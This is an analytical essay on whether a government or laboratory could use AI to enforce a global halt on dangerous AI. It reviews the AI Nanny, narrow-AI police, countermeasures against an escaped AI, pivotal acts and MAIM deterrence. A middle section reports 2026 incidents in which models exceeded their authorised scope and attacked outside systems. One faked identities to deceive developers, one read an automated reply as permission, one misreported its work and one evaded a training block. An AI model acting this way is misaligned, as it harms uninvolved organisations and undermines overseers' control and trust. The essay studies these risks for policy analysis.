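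People asked Goertzel why the Nanny wouldn't make itself a dictator. He replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. He also considered the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences.

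A strong inhibition against changing its goals addresses the worry that Goertzel's AI Nanny will drift from them, but not the worry that they will be slightly wrong from the start, because the Nanny would also resist having mistakes in them corrected. Goertzel called this a tough problem with no perfect solution. His remedy was to instruct the Nanny to be open-minded, though he admitted it might misread that instruction too. He thought its makers should get a feel for how it behaved before giving it much power.

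He also thought the difficulty would depend on how the AI worked. An AI with an explicit list of goals would be fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. One that copied the architecture of the brain, and whose designers had a weak grasp of how it worked inside, might be much harder. He expected the explicit kind to come first. But the strongest systems of 2026 are language models, which are closer to the harder case in this respect, because their developers shape their behaviour by training and can't look inside them to find a list of goals.

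Limiting the Nanny's intelligence also makes enforcement harder. Asked how the Nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the comparison fails if the people being supervised have an AI of their own. A hidden project whose AI was free to improve itself could overtake a Nanny that wasn't, so the Nanny would have to find every such project early. Its owners would be most tempted to lift the limit when a project was escaping its control, which would be a bad time to experiment.

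The rule about majorities has a similar problem. "Strong majority" might mean 60% or 90%. The Nanny also couldn't ask people before closing a laboratory by surprise, so it would have to guess what billions of people would think of the operation, and then act on that guess.

### An intelligence service with narrow AI

Turchin thinks Goertzel's Nanny would bring back the control problem it was meant to postpone, because it would itself be superintelligent. *Narrow AI Nanny* describes the difficulty as a contradiction, in which AGI must exist because only a powerful AI could police the whole world, but must not exist because nobody knows how to make it safe. Turchin considers AIs with no will of their own and AIs based on human minds, then settles on an AI without general intelligence that would get its power from huge amounts of data and money.

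His plan has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive strategic advantage by means of narrow AI, and know that you have it.
2. Use the advantage to take over the world.
3. Set up a global surveillance system, the "AI police", to control unauthorised AI research along with biological and nuclear dangers.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

Knowing that you have the advantage is hard because rivals can bluff. Turchin's example is the codebreaking machine that Alan Turing designed in the Second World War. The Allies could tell they were ahead because an enemy with a similar machine would have realised that its own codes were weak and switched to harder ones. Turchin therefore thinks the advantage should begin with information and is most likely to appear in an intelligence service. He names the US National Security Agency, which by his figures had about 40,000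 staff and a budget of around $10 billion, and the Chinese government. Such an agency can read everything that public AI researchers publish without having to publish anything itself.

Most of the power in this plan belongs to the state. The AI provides information, and the state supplies the sensors, researchers, money and nuclear weapons. Turchin suggests that the front-runner might not need to fight, since it could use its superiority to make its rivals accept inspections, perhaps after showing that it could disarm them. A software company with the same AI would know where the forbidden projects were but could not close one in another country. The plan therefore gives some support to the idea that a restricted AI could help a superpower enforce a ban, but almost none to the idea that it could replace the superpower.

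Turchin expects any advantage from narrow AI to last "no more than one year". That would make *L* at most one year, well short of the two to five years Pimpale thought a state would need to break out of nuclear deterrence. An advantage in information might work faster, but only if the other side gave in when it learned how much its opponent knew.

The state might also win with an AI that is unsuited to enforcement. Turchin notes that an AI good at gathering and analysing information could be used for police work immediately, but one good at nuclear strategy could not, so the winner would have to invent other solutions quickly.

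The AI police would identify every researcher and company capable of dangerous work, install monitoring in their laboratories, and look for early signs of trouble. His example is New Orleans, where the police used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to pick out potential criminals from their social networks and then watched them more closely. He wants a system with no blind spots, and he is particularly worried that the people running it from the centre would go unwatched. He suggests that the system might have no centre and rely on everybody being able to see everybody else, but he doesn't work out how.

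His list of dangers is long for someone describing his own plan:

- The state overestimates its advantage, and the attempted takeover starts a world war.
- The takeover succeeds and produces a totalitarian world government, which may become corrupt and eventually collapse.
- People who fight that government turn to catastrophic terrorism.
- The government avoids more advanced AI and fails to foresee new dangers, or develops it and meets the control problem after all.
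- The people behind the takeover want national or sectarian power and go on underestimating the risk from AI.
- Corrupt officials use the system for private profit, as in what Turchin calls a mafia state.

Turchin says he doesn't recommend the plan and sees "nothing good" about it. He presents it as what a hypothetical rational agent would do. He would much prefer countries to set up a committee for preventing global risks through the United Nations, though he thinks even that committee would need an AI police. Yet he writes in his conclusion that the plan may be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. These statements are compatible if he thinks every realistic option is terrible, but they don't make clear what he wants a government to do.

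The plan also relies on narrow AI advancing while general AI lags behind. That was a reasonable assumption when Turchin was writing, soon after the success of AlphaZero, a program for playing board games. But in 2026, the AIs best at breaking into networks are general ones, so an intelligence service that wanted the strongest tool would probably choose a general model and then have to control it.

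### Emergency measures against an escaped AI

If an enforcer lost control of such a model, or failed to stop somebody else's, its government would need a way to deal with an escaped AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper by RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer that RAND published in November 2025, examines three options. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Stopping a rival project is a different problem, because the project has a physical location and an owner, but the paper includes the most direct published discussion of whether a controllable AI could defeat an uncontrolled one.

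One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Such a pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, which would have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover after each one.

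Nobody knows whether this would work. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The attack could also wreck the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI. It would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that authorities who know which data centres to target would do better to cut the power to them.

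He also considers shutting down the internet, which would stop an escaped AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Engineers designed the internet to survive failures, so it has few central points to attack. One approach would disrupt the system that routes traffic, but this would require controlling most of the large network companies, many of them outside the United States. Another would disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them American. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

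Governments could also cut the internet's physical connections. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would keep some of it moving. He thinks a complete physical shutdown would be impossible in the time available. All these approaches would contain the AI without destroying it, and they would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services.

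The third option is to send limited AIs after the escaped one, and Vermeer describes two sorts. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers everywhere and use up the processing power the escaped AI needed. They would have to be good at breaking into systems and able to modify themselves fast enough to survive. Ideally they would have an off switch, but he treats this as optional because the escaped AI might find and use it. Such AIs are narrow in purpose but hardly restricted, since they spread and modify themselves and may have no off switch.

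A "hunter/killer" AI would find an escaped AI and remove it from each computer system. It would need to be skilled at hacking, strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent, and under human control or aligned with people. Vermeer suspects it may be impossible for one AI to be both strong enough and controllable, because an AI without its opponent's independence would probably lose. People could use other AIs to guard it, but the guards might slow it down too much for it to compete.

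Vermeer suggests that more computing power might make up for the restrictions. An escaped AI has to steal computing power from scattered machines, often against their defences, while the AI hunting it could have whole data centres to itself. If an AI's ability depends mainly on computing power, a restricted hunter might still win. Vermeer considers AI tools the most likely of the three options to work, though he calls them highly speculative. He concludes that the world has no reliable technical answer to a widespread rogue AI, so countries need to plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such an escape.

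An enforcer can't count on the same advantage over its rivals. A government project with its own data centres doesn't have to steal computing power, so the enforcer's AI would have to win by being more capable, which brings back the conflict between strength and control. The enforcer would have the advantage over a small hidden project with a few hundred chips. A restricted AI with much more computing power might therefore suppress small projects for years but be unable to stop a large one at the beginning.

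### Would it hit only its targets?

An enforcer that attacks computer networks must avoid those of uninvolved parties. Its AI might mostly follow its owners' wishes and still break into a bank because the bank's network was a convenient route to the target. Until 2026 this worry was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

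AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 cases, spread over ten of the runs, in which an agent had acted outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two occurred in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alarm.

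The programmer Simon Willison found none of this surprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. That is a good reason not to blame the products ordinary customers use, but it is less reassuring for an enforcer, which would also connect its AI to the internet and switch off the classifiers.

AISI then tested the behaviour in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so that the model under test could do no real damage (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for attacks on targets outside the evaluation, especially supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software that the target relies on.

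GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

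The same tests give reason to worry about relying on human approval. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused, but an official who has already approved 400 requests that day may give the next one little thought.

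OpenAI claims nearly the opposite. Its documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true, because a model might behave better across the mix of work a company tests and worse when it is attacking a network and the obvious route is closed. An enforcer would care most about the second case. AISI's result is also more independent, since OpenAI was assessing its own product.

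In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some of the company's tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. An enforcer has to rely partly on its AI's reports when deciding whether to attack, so inaccurate reports could matter as much as exceeding scope.

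According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but also more willing to continue without asking and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain described the balance between the two as difficult. This somewhat supports Vermeer's suspicion that strength and control conflict, since an enforcer would want an AI that keeps going when defenders block it. But it concerns one model from one company, and OpenAI has said it will investigate the cause. GPT-6 Astra would be a counterexample if OpenAI's account of it is right.

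Monitoring can catch some of these failures, though perhaps not fast enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, an AI that had strayed into the wrong network could be almost halfway to controlling part of it before anyone stopped it.

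AISI's simulated rates probably don't apply to enforcement operations. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, so they concentrate on situations in which models had already misbehaved. It also warns that a model may act differently when it notices that it is in a simulation, which could make the true rate higher or lower. Nobody had trained these models for enforcement, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks. If the rates did apply, and the operations were independent, the chance that ten operations would all stay on target would be 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for GPT-6 Astra.

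The models in these tests went too far in pursuing an assigned task, and the tests don't show them choosing victims for purposes of their own. Developers may find such overreach easier to correct than a hidden goal, but correction on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI cautions that its method looks for failures that earlier models have already shown, and that spotting new kinds is still an open technical problem.

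The newest results, in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), don't measure whether the models would leave a neighbouring network alone. An enforcer would need to know that as much as whether the models can break in.

To be 95% confident that an AI strays in fewer than one operation in a hundred, its owners would need to run about 300 test operations without a mistake, or about 3,000 for one in a thousand. The tests would have to resemble real operations against real defenders closely enough that the AI couldn't tell the difference, and the owners would have to start again whenever they changed the model. A narrow AI that only searches records could be fairly easy to test this way, because its mistakes would only send an inspector on a wasted journey. An AI that attacks networks would need the testing most, and the months it took would count towards *S*.

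## How would rivals respond?

While an enforcer spends months making its AI safe, other people can find out what the AI is for. Rivals who expect someone to shut them down might hurry, hide, steal the enforcer's AI or attack first, but the timing condition assumes that they carry on at their usual pace.

### The harm of intending it

Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes a hypothetical institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. By "force" he means any method that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. The institution could do this without injuring anyone, for example by wiping competitors' data, sending out tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the public with machine-written campaigns against them, or demonstrating such powers and telling them to stop "or else".

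Critch thinks the plan does harm long before there is an AGI to carry it out. The institution has to hire people who will accept a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to cooperate with other organisations. As the team grows, its members won't all know one another, and they may start to suspect colleagues with ordinary opinions of wanting to betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, and Critch expects it to be hard to stop them from doing something rash.

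Other developers will hear about the plan too, because staff change jobs and talk. They may fear for their own safety as well as their computers, since a raid on hardware could go wrong. They will also expect the winner of the race to decide how everybody's AI is made safe, which gives them a reason to take more risks to win. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to a rise in enmity, and doubling enmity can halve the leader's level of safety.

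These are predictions, and Critch doesn't give an example of an organisation where they came true. His point about fear is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the team's character. A competitor who learned of the plan would have a reason to hurry even if the team were calm and kind.

Critch also rejects the argument that the first group to build a safe AGI must destroy other projects' hardware before one of them builds an unsafe AGI. The argument assumes the group has to do everything itself, but influential outsiders could help regulate everyone.

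### Two replies to Critch

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that outsiders would help. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world still hasn't banned it, despite having plenty of ideas for regulating it and seeing frightening demonstrations. Wentworth thought AI was a harder case because its worst problems are harder to notice than a plague and there is far more money in it.

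One reader objected that dangerous viruses mostly threaten individual people, while an AI that could demonstrably overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states protect themselves. Another answered that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of the United States and China. The first reader's argument seems stronger, though a government that feels threatened by AI may respond by building its own.

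Wentworth's main objection was that Critch had listed the downsides of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing that aim to the alternative, getting all the major governments to act together. He thought the right question was which aim would do more to prevent human extinction, and he believed that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for everyone's reactions. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intention to carry it out, which has to come first and causes fear and panic in other institutions.

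Wentworth is right that a list of harms isn't a comparison. But he didn't explain where his orders of magnitude came from, and the comparison also has to include what happens when each plan fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign for a treaty has a 2% chance of success and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if it fails. A plan to act alone has a 10% chance of success, but the fear it causes lowers the chance of surviving its failure to 40%. Overall, humanity's chance of survival is 51% with the treaty campaign and 46% with the plan to act alone, even though acting alone is five times as likely to succeed.

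If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving without either plan, acting alone raises that chance to roughly 11%, compared with 3% for the other plan. Much of the disagreement between Critch and his critics therefore comes from how likely they think humanity is to survive otherwise, because someone who thinks the world will almost certainly be destroyed has little to lose by frightening people.

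Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But if a team happened to find that it could destroy every competing project, he thought perhaps it should. Such a team would have learned that AI was moving quickly, that its competitors were probably close behind, and that regulation had not prevented any of this.

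Alexander didn't think a norm in favour of acting in that situation would speed up the race. He argued that people who want power will seize it whatever the norms are, and that well-meaning teams should be happy for any other well-meaning team to get there first. He was more worried that a team would act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He thought teams should weigh the pros and cons of this as they would for any other decision, and asked whether there was any reason to expect them to be biased.

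If five teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough to use, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one team makes the mistake. The team that acts first is more likely than the others to have made it, because a team that correctly judges its AI unsafe will wait. Competitive pressure increases the risk that a team acts on such a mistake.

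Alexander's norm also depends on teams recognising each other as well-meaning. A Chinese laboratory would have no reason to believe an American laboratory's claim to be well-meaning, so it would have to treat any American lead as a possible attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Critch was writing about companies, which can do little about a frightening competitor except speed up their own work. Governments can attack one, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that they would. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

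A state watching a rival approach superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. An uncontrolled AI may destroy everyone, while a rival that keeps control may become powerful enough to dominate everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect the watching state to sabotage the project before it finishes. They expect every state to know this, so none will dare to try for a monopoly. The main trigger they have in mind for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

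They arranged the possible attacks as a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling the training of a model.
2. Open cyberattacks on the project.
3. Physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supports them.
4. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that tries the mildest methods first gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether those methods are enough. To keep the harsher ones from leading to general war, the plan would put data centres far from cities, distinguish clearly between acceptable and destabilising projects, and use AI to help with inspections.

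For MAIM to work, states must be able to see each other's projects, the projects must be vulnerable, and the threats must be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that today's projects meet the first two conditions. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats are believable because a state facing domination has a very strong motive to act, and because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

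MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, which has confused the debate. States might sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone thinks it wise. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this sabotage, and they recommend that states agree in advance on escalation steps, limits and inspections to make it less likely to start a war.

### Would the threat hold?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that the standoff exists only if each government believes that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power will try to stop it from building one, and that the attempt will either work or end in total war. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely failure is that the threat is real and nobody believes it. States have seldom launched preventive strikes, even when doing so would have made strategic sense, and North Korea correctly gambled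 that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Superintelligence is also much harder to define than a bomb, so a government would be tempted to tell itself that nothing much was happening.

The plan's biggest problem is probably deciding where the line is and how anyone would know that a rival had crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis that doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must not be able to get the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Whoever makes the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened consequences must outweigh what the state would gain, and its government must care about them.

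Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is about the latest point at which rivals could draw a line and still have time to react. Some people expect AI that does AI research to improve too fast for others to notice and respond. AI could also take over a laboratory's research gradually, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge from a distance. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections nobody would know when to carry out the threat.

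Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they haven't defined "sufficiently", and nobody has tested them by taking down the US power grid. Vagueness seems to work there because everybody recognises such an attack as hostile. A vague threat against training better models would be harder to interpret, because every AI company trains them.

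Sabotage might also only delay a project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer who notices that someone has tampered with a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. In the AI war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued their projects more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits the sample is small.

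Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that losing an AI project is much of a punishment. A state that stops voluntarily loses its project, just as it would in a successful attack, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

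Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its data centres, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Bad intelligence about a rival's AI would indeed be dangerous without MAIM, but a doctrine of acting on that intelligence probably makes it more dangerous.

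The attacker might be deterred as well. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require retaliating or knowing who was responsible, since the sabotage only has to work. That answers the objection that AI attacks are hard to trace, but the attacked government may still guess who did it and strike back.

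Delaney later put numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would in that case mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the case most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that anyone who finds MAIM plausible should also worry about how it could fail.

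### The enforcer as a target

Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a "Manhattan Project" in which one country tries to reach superintelligence first and keep a monopoly. They think no country could hide such a project and that others would treat it as a threat. An enforcer's project would look much the same to rivals, because preventing everyone else from building powerful AI would also give the enforcer a monopoly on it.

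An enforcer's good intentions would do little to reassure other governments. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They describe sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defence, and a government that expected an enforcer to destroy its AI projects would see its own sabotage the same way. Successful alignment would reduce the risk that the enforcer's AI escapes, but not the risk that it obeys its owners, which is what a foreign rival fears most once the AI works.

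A company would face its own government first. One commenter on Critch's essay thought the nearest state would seize an AGI from any group that revealed it had one. To avoid this, a company would have to keep its plan secret from the people best placed to investigate it.

A simple calculation, for illustration only, shows when a rival government might strike. Let *s* be the chance that a strike works, *p* the chance that the enforcer will dominate the rival if left alone, *V* the loss the rival would suffer, and *c* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. A strike is worth its cost when

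*s* × *p* × *V* > *c*

Suppose *s* is 0.8, *V* is 100 and *c* is 40. The left side is then 80 × *p*, so the rival strikes once it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 0.5. The table gives this threshold for other values of *s* and *c*, with *V* at 100.

| Chance that the strike works | Cost of 20 | Cost of 40 | Cost of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Never strikes |
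| 0.3 | 0.67 | Never strikes | Never strikes |

A project's intention to enforce raises *p*, the chance of domination as a rival sees it. The rival might put *p* at 0.3 for a project that only wants to sell software, and at 0.6 for one that plans to shut down everybody else. If an attack has a cost of 40 and a 0.8 chance of success, the rival would attack the second project but not the first. Critch's worry about intentions therefore also applies to governments, with worse consequences.

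An enforcer could try to make a strike less likely to succeed by hiding its data centres and defending them better. If this cut *s* from 0.8 to 0.5, a rival that put *p* at 0.6 would no longer attack. But a rival that saw the building work begin would know that it had to strike now or lose the chance, so the enforcer would be in most danger just before its defences were ready.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

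- **Delay.** A strike might only postpone domination. If the delay were worth half of *V* to the rival, the threshold in the main example would rise from 0.5 to 1, and it would never strike.
- **Accidents.** The enforcer might lose control of its AI. If the rival thought there was a 0.3 chance of domination and a separate 0.25 chance of an equally bad accident, the total of 0.55 would be enough to justify a strike.
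- **Other choices.** The rival could steal the AI, negotiate or protect its own projects instead of striking. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Better security at the enforcer could therefore make an attack more likely.
- **Several rivals.** If three governments each had an independent 20% chance of deciding to strike, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did.
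- **Mistakes.** The rival acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be far too high or too low.

A series of RAND exercises gives some evidence about how officials might estimate *p*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were playing the American side, but there is little reason to expect Chinese officials with the same belief to be calmer.

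Supporters of an enforcer argue that a short lead in AI brings decisive power. The more convincing this argument is, the more reason other governments have to attack before the lead is complete. If a lead brings only modest power, rivals have less reason to strike, but the enforcer is also less likely to be able to stop them from building unaligned AI.

### Rivals that harden themselves

Rivals may prefer to protect themselves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so no single moment gives one country complete power. He therefore wants countries to make themselves hard to attack by hiding and dispersing their AI facilities, adding spare capacity, defending against cyberattacks and physical strikes, and keeping enough military strength to retaliate. He also wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack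 each other's AI projects.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

A government that followed this advice would be much harder for an enforcer to stop. Dispersed and hidden data centres take longer to find, and spare capacity lets a project recover after an attack. An enforcer also couldn't honestly promise to leave other countries' AI projects alone, since it might have to attack them. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, most governments will have time to prepare this way before anyone is strong enough to enforce anything.

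### An attempt that is too weak

An enforcer might respond by acting early, before its rivals are ready and before its AI is overwhelmingly powerful. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers this case. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to make microscopic robots that melt every GPU. It would have to hack and sabotage existing projects, then watch the world closely to prevent new ones. Herd warns that such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

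Herd also thinks the people in charge of the first AGI may lack the nerve to try, though they might find it if the AI patiently explained what would happen once AGI spread. Governments seem bolder to him than companies and so more likely to try, but their attempt would also be more likely to start a nuclear war. In reply to a commenter, he added that hesitation might make things worse, because people who put off a bloody act may end up committing a bloodier one.

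Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of governments controlling superintelligent AIs, partly because it has survived nuclear weapons so far, although only nine countries have them. He expects the danger to grow with the number of owners, so he doesn't simply advise everyone to leave the others alone.

The war games that Abecassis described suggest that low-level sabotage doesn't always lead to war, but it also didn't stop either side from continuing. An enforcer that used only covert attacks might avoid the nuclear conflict Herd describes and still fail to stop others from building unaligned AI. To do better against a determined government, it would probably have to escalate to open attacks on data centres, and that government would then have to decide whether to fight.

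## Could many states enforce it together?

A government that has agreed to limits on AI has much less reason to fight whoever enforces them. Critch bases his alternative to the pivotal act on this kind of cooperation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he still wants humanity to make a large change of course, but he objects to relying on one company, person or AI for all of it.

### An immune system for the internet

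Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would be far more secure. The system would also include a worldwide network of emitters, ready to use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents.

Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them on their own territory. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would make the world safe, but admits that it would need much more detail to do so.

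He claims the process would be safer than a single act because the change would happen piece by piece. One country could discover that its emitters were faulty before its neighbours copied them. He also claims it would be easier because it would avoid the alarm and hostile recruiting that he expects from a laboratory planning a single act. But he concedes that spreading a job over many actors usually makes it harder, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

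### Who would monitor every computer?

Yudkowsky responded by asking Critch what "way more secure" meant, and whether it would take superhuman AIs rewriting the world's software. He asked how the "global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He thought Critch would have to make the proposal more specific before anyone could tell whether it was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

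A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems doubted that anyone could build the kind of non-nuclear pulse emitter Critch described. The realistic version might be a missile with a conventional warhead. If a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it would have to fire into another country. If it checked 10,000 large sites once a day and raised a false alarm only once in a million checks, it would still wrongly strike three or four sites a year. The commenter suggested having people review every alert before the system acted.

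Another reader worried about hacking. The detector needs constant updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, but a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates. The first commenter thought careful engineering could solve much of this, for example with simple monitoring machines that can send only fixed-format alerts. He was less hopeful about detection itself, because he wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" meant anything a machine could look for.

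These are serious problems for the immune system, but they don't rule out a pivotal process. Each government could control the emitters on its own territory, so nobody would need to fire across a border unless a state refused to take part. Monitoring doesn't require a world dictatorship either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that remain independent.

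Yudkowsky's question about states that refuse is harder to answer. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed it and then left. The world has survived those exceptions, but it might not survive even one exception to a ban on unaligned AI if a single such AI could kill everyone.

### More steps and more delay

Rob Bensinger objected in the same discussion that every added step and actor makes a plan harder to analyse and gives it another way to fail, and that design by committee could slow a promising project until it is too late. He also distinguished between an action that causes less harm itself and one that leaves people safer overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests might cause, but many more people were harmed because there weren't enough tests. Similarly, a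 cautious AGI project might harm nobody but be overtaken by one that kills everyone.

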